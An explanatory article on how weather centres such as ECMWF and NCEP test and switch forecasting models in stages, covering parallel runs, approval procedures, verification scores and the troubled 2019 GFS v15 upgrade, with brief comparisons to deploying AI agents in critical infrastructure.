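# Staged Operational Trials for AI in Safety-Critical Public Services: What Weather Forecasting Practice Offers

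## What is a staged operational trial?

In a staged operational trial, an organisation tests a new system under increasingly real conditions and decides after each stage whether to continue, stop or go back. Weather centres use such trials to replace the computer models behind storm, flood and heat warnings without interrupting the warnings. On 12 May 2026 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that serves 35 member and co-operating states, completed a large trial and updated two forecasting systems at once (ECMWF, 2026). The physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) moved to Cycle 50r1, and the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) moved to version 2. According to ECMWF's testing instructions, users had by then had almost three months to try the new physics-based output beside the old, and four weeks to try the new AI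 output.

The two systems had to change together because the AI model takes its starting point from the physics-based one. When ECMWF staff gave the old AI model data from the new physics-based system, its forecasts got worse. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, describe how they retrained it with the help of five months of prototype data. The retrained model handled the new data better than the old one did. ECMWF judged the upgrade worth making even though errors for near-surface temperature in parts of the Arctic were some 30% larger than with the old pair of systems, measured against ECMWF's own estimates of the weather.

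### From observation to warning

A forecast begins with measurements from satellites, weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. *From space to forecast*, by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, puts ECMWF's daily intake at around 800 million observations, of which around 60 million become available to the IFS after quality control. These observations still leave gaps, and satellites do not measure temperature or humidity directly. So the centre takes a short forecast from its previous run as a first guess and corrects it with the new observations. Meteorologists call the first guess the background, the corrected state the analysis, and the procedure data assimilation. ECMWF's *Data assimilation* describes this as a loop in which each analysis starts a new forecast, which supplies the background for the next analysis.

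The forecast model then carries the analysis forward in time. Small errors in the starting state can grow into different weather days later, so ECMWF runs an ensemble of 51 forecasts, with one from its best estimate and 50 with slight changes to the starting conditions and the model. The spread among them indicates how predictable the weather is. From these runs the centre produces maps, probabilities, cyclone tracks and data files. Human forecasters in national weather services then interpret the output and adjust it for local conditions, which the Met Office's *How weather forecasts are created* calls expert refinement.

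Many other computer systems sit between the centre and those forecasters. National services run detailed regional models for the next few hours or days, and these models need boundary data, which describe the weather arriving at the edges of the region. The data often come from ECMWF, according to ECMWF's *Serving meteorology*. In a 2016 count by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), 98 of 189 countries reported running regional models on boundary data from a global model, either their own or another's. Forty-five centres used the American global model for this and 27 used ECMWF's. The count is ten years old, but it gives an idea of how many forecasts depend on a few global models.

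These systems run to a timetable. ECMWF's *Minutes matter* describes four deliveries a day to more than a thousand users, who use much of the data within minutes of its production. ECMWF sets delivery targets in minutes for the fields that national services need to start their own models or trigger warnings, and it keeps duplicate equipment in separate data halls in case one fails. ECMWF's forecasts and the flood forecasts built on them gave signs of high flood risk almost a week before Storm Boris flooded parts of Europe in September 2024. A centre that closed for a week to install a new model could miss a storm like that. It would also interrupt its own forecasting cycle, because each analysis starts from a recent short forecast.

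It is also not enough for the new model to be more accurate. ECMWF's *Confirmation* (2026) of the May date warned users that the changes could "critically impact your processing chains". Some of those changes were as minor as new file names. Altintas, Kuilman and colleagues (2026), in *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*, told users that they might find files missing on the day if they did not test their data feeds. A warning system that looks for a file under its old name will fail, even if the forecast in the renamed file is better.

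### Three kinds of model

A physics-based model computes the weather from equations of motion, heat and moisture. The IFS does this on a grid with points about 9 km apart and needs a supercomputer to do it.

An AI weather model starts from the same analysis but estimates what comes next from patterns in decades of past weather instead of solving equations. When ECMWF (2025) brought the first version of the AIFS into full service, it estimated that a forecast needed roughly a thousandth of the energy the physics-based model uses. According to ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the AI model's errors are typically 5–15% lower than those of its physics-based counterpart for most quantities in the medium range. But the same report calls the physics-based ensemble indispensable for fine detail and for interactions between atmosphere, ocean and ice. The AI model also still depends on the physics-based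 system for its analysis.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which can converse, write code and act through software tools. A frontier model is an agent when it takes actions in a computer or control system rather than only giving answers. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), a study from Australia's national science agency, examines how such tools enter critical infrastructure, meaning services such as power, water and health care whose failure endangers life or the economy. It traces the difficulty to the models' non-deterministic and emergent behaviour. The same request can bring different answers, and a model can do things that nobody specified.

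AI weather models and frontier models are both called AI and both learn from data, but they have little else in common. An AI weather model does the same task every six hours, taking in numbers on a grid and returning numbers on a grid, and forecasters can check its output against the observed weather within days. A frontier model in a control room might summarise an alarm log in one minute and draft a switching order in the next, and no later measurement will show whether many of its outputs were right.

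### The ladder of stages

A staged trial usually begins with a retrospective run, followed by a parallel run, an expert test bed, limited use, full service, and then monitoring with a fallback. Each stage exposes faults that the one before it could not. The order varies between organisations. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), parent agency of the US National Weather Service, grades new systems on nine readiness levels. In the version used by its space weather centre, NOAA (2023) places the test bed at level 6, live data streams at level 7 and a run in parallel with production at level 8, so expert testing comes before the final parallel run.

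In a **retrospective run**, scientists start the new model from past dates, give it only the information available at the time, and compare its output with what happened. The great advantage is the number of forecasts they can test. *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026) tested forecasts up to six weeks ahead using runs that began on the first of every month from 1994 to 2021. That makes 336 starting dates, which a live trial would take 28 years to collect. Verification, the scoring of forecasts against observations, can then cover many seasons and some rare events.

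This stage is harder for learned models, because they can't be tested fairly on the years they were trained on. ECMWF trained the ensemble version of AIFS v2 on weather from 1979 to 2022 and refined it on further data, so a good score on a storm from 2015 would be weak evidence of its skill. ECMWF's published comparison covers January to March 2026. Results also depend on the choice of cases and scores. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) contrasts two studies. One found AI models worse than physics-based ones at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and the other found them slightly better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) has since found AI ensembles better even on record heat, and attributes much of the first study's result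 to the design of the comparison, but its own evidence is one year of forecasts of one variable.

**Parallel run.** The new system now works on live inputs alongside the old one, which the service still relies on. This tests how the new system handles late or damaged observations, a busy computer and a forecast deadline, none of which an archive of tidy past cases can test. In *IFS Cycle 50r1 enters the Release Candidate Phase* (2026), ECMWF offered users the new output in near real time but barred them from using it in operations. They could look at it, score it and run it through copies of their own systems.

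Outside meteorology, such a trial is usually called shadow mode, and the AI's output often stays hidden. One hospital evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran its AI on real patients' images without showing the results to radiologists or clinicians. Medical researchers also call this a silent trial. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, adds that the AI must be frozen so that it does not change during the trial. It cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that terms and reporting differ widely and that no formal guidance exists. (The unrelated term "shadow AI", the subject of Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, refers to staff using AI tools that their organisation has not approved.) Hiding the output is not enough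 when the AI is an agent, because an agent can also change other systems. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends a version of shadow mode in which the agent receives real inputs but the surrounding software blocks anything it tries to write or change outside.

There is some experimental evidence that shadow running is useful. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a simulated robot arm went through six rounds of upgrades to its AI components. Shadow running exposed 40% of the regressions (things the new version did worse) that isolated testing had missed. When upgrades were installed with no checks, unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. The full staged procedure prevented all unsafe activations, but the task completion rate was slightly lower, at 67.4% against 72.9%. A simulated robot arm is very different from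 a power grid, so these figures should not be generalised far.

**Expert test bed.** In a test bed, working experts use experimental systems on live cases and rate them. This tests whether a forecaster on a night shift can make sense of the output, while a parallel run can show that it is accurate and on time. Davidson, Tuell and colleagues (2011), in *Recommended Guidelines for testbeds and proving grounds*, wanted such testing to lead to "go/no go" decisions based on measured accuracy, users' judgement of whether the product helps, and engineering readiness, which includes reliability, security and backup. They also asked for evidence of the effect on workload. Go/no-go criteria are conditions of this kind, written down in advance. Davidson (2018), in *NOAA Testbeds and Proving Grounds*, counted about 100 tests a year, with roughly a third of the candidates ready for operations and nearly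 all the rest going back for more development.

**Limited use.** A few people now rely on the new system for the first time, or it controls a small part of the work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn by trial and error, places a "canary" release at this stage, after shadow mode. This is a small, guarded deployment that can fail without taking the whole service down. The nearest equivalent in forecasting is publishing output marked as experimental, as ECMWF did for some months with its first AI model. The stage matters most for systems that act. An agent that opens a valve changes the readings it will receive next, whereas a forecast does not alter the weather. Shadow mode cannot test this effect because the agent does not control the valve.

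In **full service**, every user depends on the system, in every season and at every hour. ECMWF provides round-the-clock support once a system is operational. Full service also brings unusual combinations of users, software and weather that did not occur in any trial group.

**Monitoring with a fallback.** Verification continues after the switch. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes continual checks on accuracy, published statistics and a yearly review by a committee of its member states. ECMWF's *Blog from May, 2026* (2026) notes that staff also recalibrate a separate rainfall product, which draws on the model's output, with each new version of the IFS. Only long use can reveal problems such as a gradual loss of accuracy or a fault that appears once a year.

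The fallback is the older system or manual procedure that can take over if the new one fails. It needs its own testing. In robot experiments by Qin and colleagues, going back to the earlier version succeeded in only 79.8% of the cases where behaviour had drifted after an upgrade. A fallback can also get worse when a system it depends on changes. The old AIFS became a poorer substitute for the new one on 12 May 2026, because the physics-based system that fed it changed that day. To recover the old performance in full, ECMWF would have had to restore the earlier versions of both systems.

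Weather forecasting has a tested routine for replacing a model that lives depend on. It is far less certain how much of that routine works for an AI that converses and acts, and there is little evidence so far. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* sorted published studies by how realistic their tests were: 103 relied mainly on benchmark datasets, 38 used simulated settings, 30 used past clinical data and six were pilot deployments.

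## How does a forecasting centre switch models, step by step?

The National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), a branch of the US National Weather Service, run the national forecast models and publish their procedure for replacing them. The current text is version 2.0 of NCEP's *Environmental Equivalence 2 (EE2) Consolidated Document* (2018), which NCEP lists as the process for new and upgraded models, together with a set of coding standards. "Environmental equivalence" means that developers should work on computers set up like those of the live service, so that a model that runs for them will also run there. NCEP began this work in 2011, after an outside review found that its developers and operations staff did not work together well, particularly when putting new models into service.

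According to *Communicating NCEP Model Upgrades* (Klemmer, 2018), NCEP upgrades 25 models in an average year, and the operations staff's part of each upgrade takes up to 15 weeks. At that rate, about seven upgrades could be under way at once.

### From proposal to approval

Developers start with a project charter 6 to 18 months before the planned switch. It covers the reasons for the change, the expected benefits, the risks, the test plan and the funding. The directors then receive a one-page summary with green, yellow and red ratings at a quarterly briefing.

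About six months ahead, the developers hold a kickoff meeting with Central Operations, the separate unit that installs and runs the models. The developers bring estimates of the computing time and disk space they will need, and a list of the products that will change. An upgrade that needs at least three times the computing power of the current version must also go before a resources committee. The operations staff bring a list of known faults in the current version, and the developers must fix each one or explain in writing why they can't. Those at the meeting must also decide who will adapt the many small jobs that use the model's output, such as those that produce text bulletins and charts. NCEP admits that this has been difficult, because developers do not normally test those jobs.

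Four to six months before the switch, the developers stop changing the model so that everyone evaluates the same version. They run it on live data and, ideally, on past cases. Evaluators inside and outside the Weather Service then have at least 30 days to study the results. If NCEP lacks the computing power to rerun whole seasons, evaluators can ask for particular past cases, so the developers do not choose all the cases. Major upgrades get far more testing. For version 16 of the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main US global model, developers tested the model on part of the 2018 hurricane season and the whole period from May 2019 onwards, according to the National Weather Service's *Upgrade NCEP Global Forecast Systems (GFS) to v16* (2021).

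The change then needs two approvals. The developers first present the results to their own director and managers, who sit as a Change Control Board. If that director signs off, the developers brief the NCEP director on the science, and the evaluators discuss their findings. Purely technical changes can skip this scientific review, but only if the NCEP director's office agrees in writing.

In 2025, evaluators at this stage found two faults in the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS), a detailed regional model that replaced four older systems in November 2026. *RRFS/REFS Webinar* (Pyle, 2026) reports that the model made the Great Salt Lake and other western lakes too large, and the air near the ground too moist in very dry regions. The second fault matters for fire forecasts because overly moist air makes the fire risk look lower than it is. The evaluation led to the model's approval, but the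 switch was delayed for other reasons, and the developers used the time to fix both faults. This was sensible, but it means the version that went into service was not quite the one evaluators had judged in 2025.

### The operations staff take over

After the director gives scientific approval, the developers hand over a labelled copy of the code with release notes. Between 13 and 5 weeks before the switch, Central Operations builds the model from that code and looks for compiler warnings, memory leaks and similar faults. It also withholds input data to see how the model responds. If it finds serious deficiencies, it sends the whole package back.

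The missing-data tests are needed because a model that has lost half its observations may still produce a plausible forecast, and nobody using it would know it was worse than usual. Under the coding standards of NCEP (2022), a job must stop immediately with a clear error message if an essential file is missing. If it can continue without the file or with backup data, it must log a warning. NCEP considers this fast diagnosis necessary for its record of delivering more than 99% of its products on time.

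The same standards distinguish three environments, called "test", "para" (for parallel) and "prod" (for production). Moving a model from development to production should require changing only a few settings, such as directory names, so nobody should need to edit the model itself after testing.

About five weeks before the switch, Central Operations starts a 30-day stability test with the model in its final production configuration. If the model crashes, a bug appears or a downstream system has trouble, the developers or operations staff fix the problem and the 30 days start again. A fault on day 29 sets the test back almost a month, so handing over an unfinished model risks a long delay. The rarer a remaining fault is, the more likely the test is to miss it. The National Weather Service's *Webinar Notes* (2026) confirm that RRFS also had to run this way for at least 30 days.

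After a successful test, Central Operations gives the NCEP director a technical briefing. If the director approves, the switch follows about a week later.

### Some less obvious rules

Developers must run the same job twice and check that the results match down to the last bit, then repeat the check with a different arrangement of processors. Small differences grow as a forecast runs, so without this rule a developer who changed one line of code could not tell whether the change or chance had altered the forecast. Repeatability also helps when a job fails at night, because operations staff usually start by running it again to see whether it fails at the same point.

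Jobs that take longer than 15 minutes must also be able to resume where they stopped, and a restart must not delay products by more than 15 minutes.

The NCEP director must approve any change that would make products arrive more than five minutes later than they do now, since a slightly better forecast can be useless if it arrives too late. Developers cannot reliably measure the delay because they share busy development computers, so Central Operations checks it again on the production machine. Version 16 of the GFS went ahead even though its main atmospheric output arrived 8 to 11 minutes later than its predecessor's, and some wave products up to 85 minutes later because the wave forecast now ran to 16 days instead of seven and a half. Before a 2020 upgrade of the global ensemble, the National Weather Service's *Soliciting Comments on the Changes to Product Timeliness* (2020) invited public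 comment on later delivery.

**Tests of downstream systems.** NCEP keeps a spreadsheet of which models depend on which. The maintainers of a dependent system should run it from end to end on the new model's output, preferably one to two months before the new model's developers hand over their code. If a model has too many dependants to run them all in a long parallel, Central Operations runs a test of the full production suite. At worst, a downstream model stops working. It may also keep running but get worse or better without its developers knowing why, which is harder to notice. When NCEP upgraded the GFS in July 2017, the developers of the North American Mesoscale model (NAM), a regional model that takes its boundary data from the GFS, had to make significant changes too.

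Developers who change a dependent system only to keep it working are exempt from the full upgrade process. NCEP tells them not to fix other known faults at the same time. This keeps operations staff focused on the main upgrade and makes the cause of any new problem easier to find.

A version number has three parts. The first changes when the model is fundamentally different, the second when users might notice a change in skill or delivery time, and the third when developers have only fixed something. Users can tell from the number how much testing to do. Version 4.0.0 of the NAM, a major upgrade, went into service in March 2017. Soon after the switch, a forecaster noticed a wind direction error in one set of output, which had gone unnoticed in development and in every earlier test. Version 4.0.1 corrected it. Version 4.1.0 contained the changes that followed the GFS upgrade.

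**Notice and comment.** Around the time of the kickoff meeting, the Weather Service publishes a description of the planned change and usually allows 30 days for comments. It issues a formal notice at least 30 days before any output changes or disappears. Central Operations then uses software to compare the old and new output and looks for changes that the notice leaves out. If it finds one, the developers must correct either the notice or the model. Meanwhile, users can download test data from a separate website, which Klemmer says is meant to prevent confusion with the live data.

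The RRFS case gives some idea of what users can achieve this way. The National Weather Service (2025) took comments until 26 July 2025 on its plan to retire the older models. Its May notice, *Implementation of the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS)* (2026), set the switch for 31 August. When the start of the public test feed slipped, a participant in a June webinar asked whether the switch would also move, to give users time to test. The National Weather Service moved the start of the test feed from 7 July to 11 August and the switch to 6 October, which kept about eight weeks between them. It also added a coarser version of the data for all of North America, which users had requested. The switch eventually took place in the first week of November, according to *NOAA weather forecasting hits key milestone with Rapid Refresh Forecast System debut* (2026), an announcement from CIRES, a research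 institute that helped build the model.

Some forecasters asked to see the old NAM and the new model side by side for at least one storm and snow season, because they had spent decades learning the NAM's flaws and how to allow for them. The National Weather Service declined, saying that it lacked the computing power and bandwidth to run and distribute both, and that data from the development version had been public for over a year. The lack of a season-long comparison is a weakness in the US procedure. A parallel run takes roughly as many resources as a second service, and the agency could sustain one for weeks but not for a winter. It also planned to retire the old models on the day of the switch, so they would not be kept running as a fallback.

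Notice can also come after the change. The National Weather Service published *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) on the afternoon of 27 July 2026, after the upgrade had taken effect with that day's 12 UTC run (8 am in Washington). This is not necessarily a breach of the 30-day rule, which applies to changes in output, but the usual notice is five weeks.

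### Critical weather days

The Weather Service halts changes on what it calls critical weather days, including upgrades that have passed every test. During a hurricane, for example, forecasters need every product on time, and the staff who would repair a failed switch are also busy.

The National Weather Service's *Critical Weather Days* (2022) gives the thresholds, which include a hurricane or tsunami watch or warning for the United States, the highest risk category for excessive rainfall, a severe geomagnetic storm, and a nuclear emergency near a large city. The freeze covers new models, maintenance in data centres, and tests that might disturb operations. It also covers changes to backup systems, because backups are most likely to be needed on such days. A lower level, "enhanced caution", lets most changes go ahead after a manager reviews them that morning.

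Officials can grant an exception when leaving a system alone would be riskier than changing it.

In March 2021 the rule delayed the upgrade of the GFS to version 16, which developers had spent nearly two years preparing. The director of NCEP postponed it to Monday 22 March because of a critical weather day. The delay did little harm because the old model could keep running. Freezes can also happen for reasons other than weather. NOAA's *Critical Weather Day has been extended thru April 24, 2024 0000Z* (2024) records a freeze of more than six days while staff restored a data centre in Maryland.

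For RRFS, the agency set a stricter condition that it would postpone the switch until a quiet weekday if there was any significant weather, even below the official thresholds.

### Urgent fixes

The usual procedure takes months, which is too slow when a live model crashes, so NCEP also has a faster route called an accelerated implementation. It uses this route for sudden changes in incoming data, such as a new file format for observations, and for direct orders from senior management as well.

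When a live model fails and a rerun does not help, Central Operations calls the model's developers, who must be reachable in the evenings and on holidays. The developers supply a repair or a workaround, and the operations staff save the files from the failed run so that the developers can look for the cause later. Whoever makes the fix has to document it. NCEP learned this from the first version of its procedure, under which staff shared many "small changes" outside the code archive. These became "practical nightmares" at the next upgrade, when developers worked from code that lacked them.

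### ECMWF's three phases

ECMWF divides the work differently. Altintas and colleagues set out the timetable for Cycle 50r1 of its physics-based system, the IFS. In an alpha phase, staff tested the science and the software. In a beta phase, the new system first caught up with the present and then ran in real time. In the release candidate phase, ECMWF opened the output to users for testing. It had declared the cycle ready for implementation in September 2025, eight months before the switch, but work continued. ECMWF warned users that archived data from before the release candidate phase might contain errors that staff had since fixed.

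The dates moved several times. In December, ECMWF planned to begin the release candidate phase in late January 2026 (*Data Support News*, 2025), but the first test data came from the 12 UTC run on 18 February. At that stage, ECMWF planned about two months of testing and a switch in April. It later settled on 12 May for the switch.

The AI models had much less time. ECMWF had planned to open their release candidate phase in late March and keep it open for about one working month. The phase opened on 14 April (ECMWF, 2026), but the switch stayed on 12 May. That left roughly the planned month but no spare time, so a serious fault in the AI output would have forced ECMWF to choose between a short retest and a delay to both systems.

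ECMWF asks each user to confirm that they are ready for the change. Users with access to its test system can adjust their data orders there, try the new files and then turn on a switch labelled "Ready to Migrate". Their tested settings go live on the day of the change. ECMWF locks all settings a week beforehand to prevent untested last-minute changes. If a user never turns the switch on, ECMWF keeps their old order and makes only the changes that the new system requires, so that one user cannot delay everyone else.

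To protect the live service, ECMWF sent automatic test deliveries in the gaps between operational ones, up to two days late. Users could check the names and contents of the files, but they could not rehearse a normal morning with its deadlines. National weather services could partly make up for this by setting their urgent jobs to start automatically when the test system reached a given point in its run.

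As it had announced, ECMWF switched its weather forecasts to the new cycle with the 06 UTC run on 12 May and its air quality forecasts with the 12 UTC run. The first re-forecasts from the new cycle followed a few days later. Users need these to compare a forecast with the model's own normal climate.

### Who decides

In the US procedure, developers propose a change, users evaluate it, operations staff test it and a director decides whether to adopt it. This division of labour helps because each group notices different things. Developers know the model best, but they also most want it to succeed. Forecasters can say whether it misleads them in particular conditions, such as a dry western summer. Operations staff have little reason to care whether the science is elegant, and they have to deal with the model if it fails overnight.

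The separation is far from complete. Developers run the scientific evaluation themselves and use the letter to tell evaluators what to expect. For most of the large models, the developers and the operations staff have both worked within NCEP, so the director who approves the switch is also responsible for the people who built the model. No outside regulator has to approve the switch. Evaluators can object but have no veto, and the forecasters who wanted another winter with the NAM did not get it.

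Separating developers from operations staff also causes problems. For security reasons, NCEP gave the two groups separate code archives, and each group then made changes the other did not know about. NCEP concluded in its own review that this had "paralyzed" one of the main aims of its first procedure. The second version tries to add shared records and a common set of tools without merging the two teams.

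After the director approves a national model upgrade, a critical weather day can still stop it. The senior duty meteorologist on shift at Central Operations makes the final decision to declare one. The upgrade can then go ahead only if the Weather Service's chief operating officer, the director of NCEP or Central Operations, or someone they have designated grants an exception.

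## What must a new model show before the switch?

Written standards for approving a switch to a new model are rare, but NCEP (2007) set out a short list of criteria for upgrades to its global and regional models. Developers had to test a new global model for at least six weeks each in summer and winter. Its forecasts had to be at least as skilful as those of the model already in service on a list of standard scores, at ranges from six hours to 15 days.

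Some requirements were stricter than others. The new model had to match or beat the old one on the large-scale pressure pattern in each hemisphere, on winds at two heights, and on how closely it fitted measured temperatures and winds over the first 48 hours. For hurricane tracks and for rainfall over the mainland United States, NCEP wanted "equivalent" performance. Secondary quantities such as moisture and stratospheric temperature only had to be "acceptable". The upgrade also could not substantially degrade the forecast of any other field in the service.

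Six specialist centres also judged the forecasts by eye. The rain and snow centre looked at the first five days, the severe-storm centre at the first three and the climate centre at the second week. The others examined aviation weather, the tropics and storms forming at sea. Besides accuracy, NCEP required that the model fit into the time and memory available on the production computer, and that its own staff be able to understand and modify the code "without excessive difficulty". If a worthwhile upgrade needed more computing power than NCEP had, NCEP postponed it until it had its next computer.

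The list is almost 20 years old, and a public successor is hard to find, but the scores are still in use. Shi (2026) used two of the usual ones, anomaly correlation and temperature bias, to compare the National Weather Service's AI global model with version 16 of the physics-based GFS.

### As good everywhere, or better on average?

NCEP requires a new model to do more than improve the forecast on average, because each user depends on only part of the forecast. For example, a port on the Gulf of Mexico gains nothing from better forecasts for Siberia if hurricane track forecasts get worse.

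Averages can also hide large losses of accuracy for a few people. Suppose a new model cuts the error by 2% in 95 regions and raises it by 20% in five others. If the regions started out with similar errors, the average error still falls by 0.9%. Averages can hide faults in rare weather too. A city may have only a few days of heavy snow in a year, so even a serious fault on those days hardly changes the average error for the year.

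Taken literally, "at least as good everywhere" would block almost every upgrade. A global model produces hundreds of fields for many regions and forecast ranges, and some scores will get worse by chance alone. The old model has also been tuned for years, and some of its errors cancel each other out, so correcting one can make the forecast worse until someone finds the other.

NCEP dealt with this by leaving room for judgement. It gave no figure for "substantial", "equivalent" or "acceptable", and a regional model only had to match its predecessor at a majority of the pressure levels between 850 and 200 hPa. This is probably unavoidable, but somebody must then decide how much loss is too much. ECMWF made such a decision in May 2026, when it went ahead with its joint upgrade despite larger temperature errors in parts of the Arctic.

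### The main scores

**Root mean square error** measures the typical size of the errors. If f is the forecast value, o the observed value and N the number of comparisons, then

RMSE = √[ Σ(f − o)² / N ]

Squaring makes large errors count for more. Three perfect temperature forecasts and one that is wrong by 2°C have the same RMSE, 1°C, as four forecasts that are each wrong by 1°C. Squaring also removes the sign of each error, so meteorologists look separately at the average of f − o, called the bias. A model with a cold bias of 2°C forecasts temperatures that are on average 2°C too low.

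RMSE favours smooth forecasts, which is a well-known weakness. A model that predicts a narrow band of strong wind slightly too far north is wrong both where the wind should have been and where the model put it, while a model that predicts no band at all is wrong only in the first place. Yang (2018), in *GDAS/GFS V15.0.0 Upgrades for Q2FY2019*, reported that in testing, version 15 of the GFS had larger wind errors in the stratosphere than the old model, but about the same as ECMWF's. The developers believed that the old model scored better there because it smoothed the winds too much.

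**Anomaly correlation** measures whether the forecast has the right pattern of departures from normal. If c is the climate average for the place and date, and a is the later analysis (the centre's best estimate of what happened), then

AC = Σ(f − c)(a − c) / √[ Σ(f − c)² × Σ(a − c)² ]

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast with no resemblance to what happened scores about 0. Centres most often apply the score to the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, roughly 5.5 km up, because the pattern there shows where the large weather systems are and how they are moving. They usually weight each grid point by the area it represents. Subtracting c matters because any model can predict that the Arctic will be colder than the tropics. The score does not depend on the overall size of the departures, so a forecast with every departure in the right place and with the right sign, but half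 the right size, would still score 1.

Rain forecasts need different scores, because users often want to know whether rain will exceed some amount, such as 25 mm in a day. Each grid point then counts as a hit if the model predicted rain above that amount and it fell, a miss if it fell but the model did not predict it, a false alarm if the model predicted it but it did not fall, and a correct negative if the model did not predict it and it did not fall.

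**Frequency bias** compares how often the model predicts the event with how often it occurs:

Frequency bias = (hits + false alarms) / (hits + misses)

A value of 1 means that the model predicts the event as often as it happens, though not necessarily in the right places. The **threat score** covers the places:

Threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

Some hits are luck, and a model that predicts rain more often will have more of them. The **equitable threat score** (ETS) subtracts the number of hits, h, that a random forecast would get if it predicted the event equally often:

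h = (hits + false alarms) × (hits + misses) / N

ETS = (hits − h) / (hits + misses + false alarms − h)

Here is an invented example with 1,000 grid points, at 80 of which heavy rain fell.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 50 | 60 |
| Misses | 30 | 20 |
| False alarms | 30 | 80 |
| Correct negatives | 890 | 840 |
| Frequency bias | 1.0 | 1.75 |
| Threat score | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Hits expected by chance (h) | 6.4 | 11.2 |
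| Equitable threat score | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The new model catches ten more heavy rain events than the old one, which raises the detection rate from 63% to 75%. A developer could truthfully report that improvement, but the new model also produces 50 more false alarms. It predicts heavy rain almost twice as often as it occurs, and its equitable threat score is clearly worse. The share of correct answers is a poor guide here because a model that never predicted heavy rain would be right at 92% of the points, compared with 94% for the old model and 90% for the new one.

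The forecast's value depends on the user as well as the scores. If a miss costs a city more than five times as much as a false alarm, the city is better off with the new model, despite its false alarms. But a general public service has to keep people's trust in its warnings, and would find a frequency bias of 1.75 hard to defend.

### Version 15 of the Global Forecast System

In 2018, NCEP was preparing its biggest change to the GFS in decades. It wanted to replace the dynamical core, the part of the model that calculates how air moves, with one called FV3. The old type of core had been in service since 1980. NCEP also faced public pressure to improve the model. According to Axios' *America's upgraded weather forecast model still lags behind Europe* (2019), the GFS had failed to predict several days ahead that Hurricane Sandy would turn towards New Jersey in 2012, while the European model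 had predicted the turn a week before.

The testing went far beyond the 2007 minimum. The developers froze the code in March 2018 and began a live parallel run on 1 April. They also reran forecasts for three summers and three winters, starting in 2015. Yang counted about 2,000 days of forecasts in all, including some periods run twice with different settings.

The results were good. The anomaly correlation for five-day forecasts of the northern hemisphere rose by 0.011, about a quarter of what the US model had gained between 2008 and 2017. The equitable threat score for rain over the mainland United States improved for almost all amounts and at every forecast range. For storms outside the tropics, the average position error after five days fell from 282 to 213 nautical miles, although the samples differed slightly, with 239 cases for the new model and 281 for the old.

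The new model also had weaknesses. It was much too cold over Alaska and too dry in moderate rain. Its Atlantic hurricane tracks were better on average for the first five days but worse on days six and seven. The National Hurricane Center reported that the model's Atlantic tracks were worse for storms already at hurricane strength. This shows why an average is not enough. Weather Underground's *NOAA's New Global Model* (2019) explained that the improvement came largely from weaker storms, while the strongest ones matter most for evacuations.

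Under a strict reading of the 2007 criteria, worse track forecasts for actual hurricanes could have been a reason to refuse the new model. But Yang concluded in the briefing that the benefits "greatly overweigh the concerns" and asked for approval. The NCEP director's office approved the switch in October 2018, with the change planned for 24 January 2019.

#### Two fixes that backfired

The model had changed during the evaluation. *Status update on GFSv15 (FV3-based GFS)* (Gross, 2019) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. Brian Gross was director of NCEP's Environmental Modeling Center, which develops the model.

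The first problem was that snow on the ground did not melt enough in warm conditions. In July 2018, the developers changed how the atmospheric part of the model passed snow amounts to the land-surface part. This had an unintended effect in winter storms with temperatures near freezing. In cold conditions, the model calculated snow from the total precipitation instead of the frozen share, so mixed rain and snow could pile up as if it were all snow.

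The second problem was that the model had been using the wrong angle for the sun. The developers corrected this in September, but the correction worsened a cold bias in the lower atmosphere that the error had partly offset.

The two effects reinforced each other, because colder air brought more places close to freezing. In the autumn, the developers found a third fault, a wrong setting for humidity over ice that made the data assimilation system cool the polar regions too much.

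#### The first live winter

On 4 December 2018, the new model predicted a major snowstorm for Washington five days later, and the storm missed the city. Samenow (2019) collected more cases in the *Washington Post*. In Boston, which had received only six inches (15 cm) of snow all winter, a television meteorologist said the model had predicted several 30-inch snowfalls. Many other forecasters complained publicly when the National Weather Service announced 20 March as the tentative date for the switch. Cliff Mass, a professor of atmospheric sciences at the University of Washington, traced the excess snow to near-ground temperatures that were far too low in forecasts for more than a few days ahead.

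The Weather Service at first defended the model. Its director, Louis Uccellini, cited "rigorous and unprecedented testing" over three summers, winters and hurricane seasons. Ryan Maue, a meteorologist who helped run a private forecast website, argued that users would have to get used to it. He said the old model had been tuned to perform as well as it could, while the new one had more room to improve. That argument is reasonable for a small bias that forecasters can learn to subtract, but weaker when the model predicts false snowstorms over some of the country's largest cities and other computer systems use the output without a forecaster in between.

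By 25 February, the developers were delaying the 30-day stability test to fix the snow totals and the cold bias, according to notes from a meeting at NCEP (2019). Novak (2019) announced the official pause the next day in *GFS Version 15 Model Implementation Schedule is Paused*, describing both faults and calling feedback from outside users "crucial in improving the model".

Luck played some part in this. A five-week partial government shutdown began in late December and made the January date impossible. CNN's *US more vulnerable to the next hurricane season and other extreme weather* (2019) reported that only one of about 200 people at the modelling centre was at work, and that the others could not log in to check on their models. Without the shutdown, the faulty model might have gone into service a month before the pause, though a full staff might also have noticed the trouble sooner.

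#### Repair and switch

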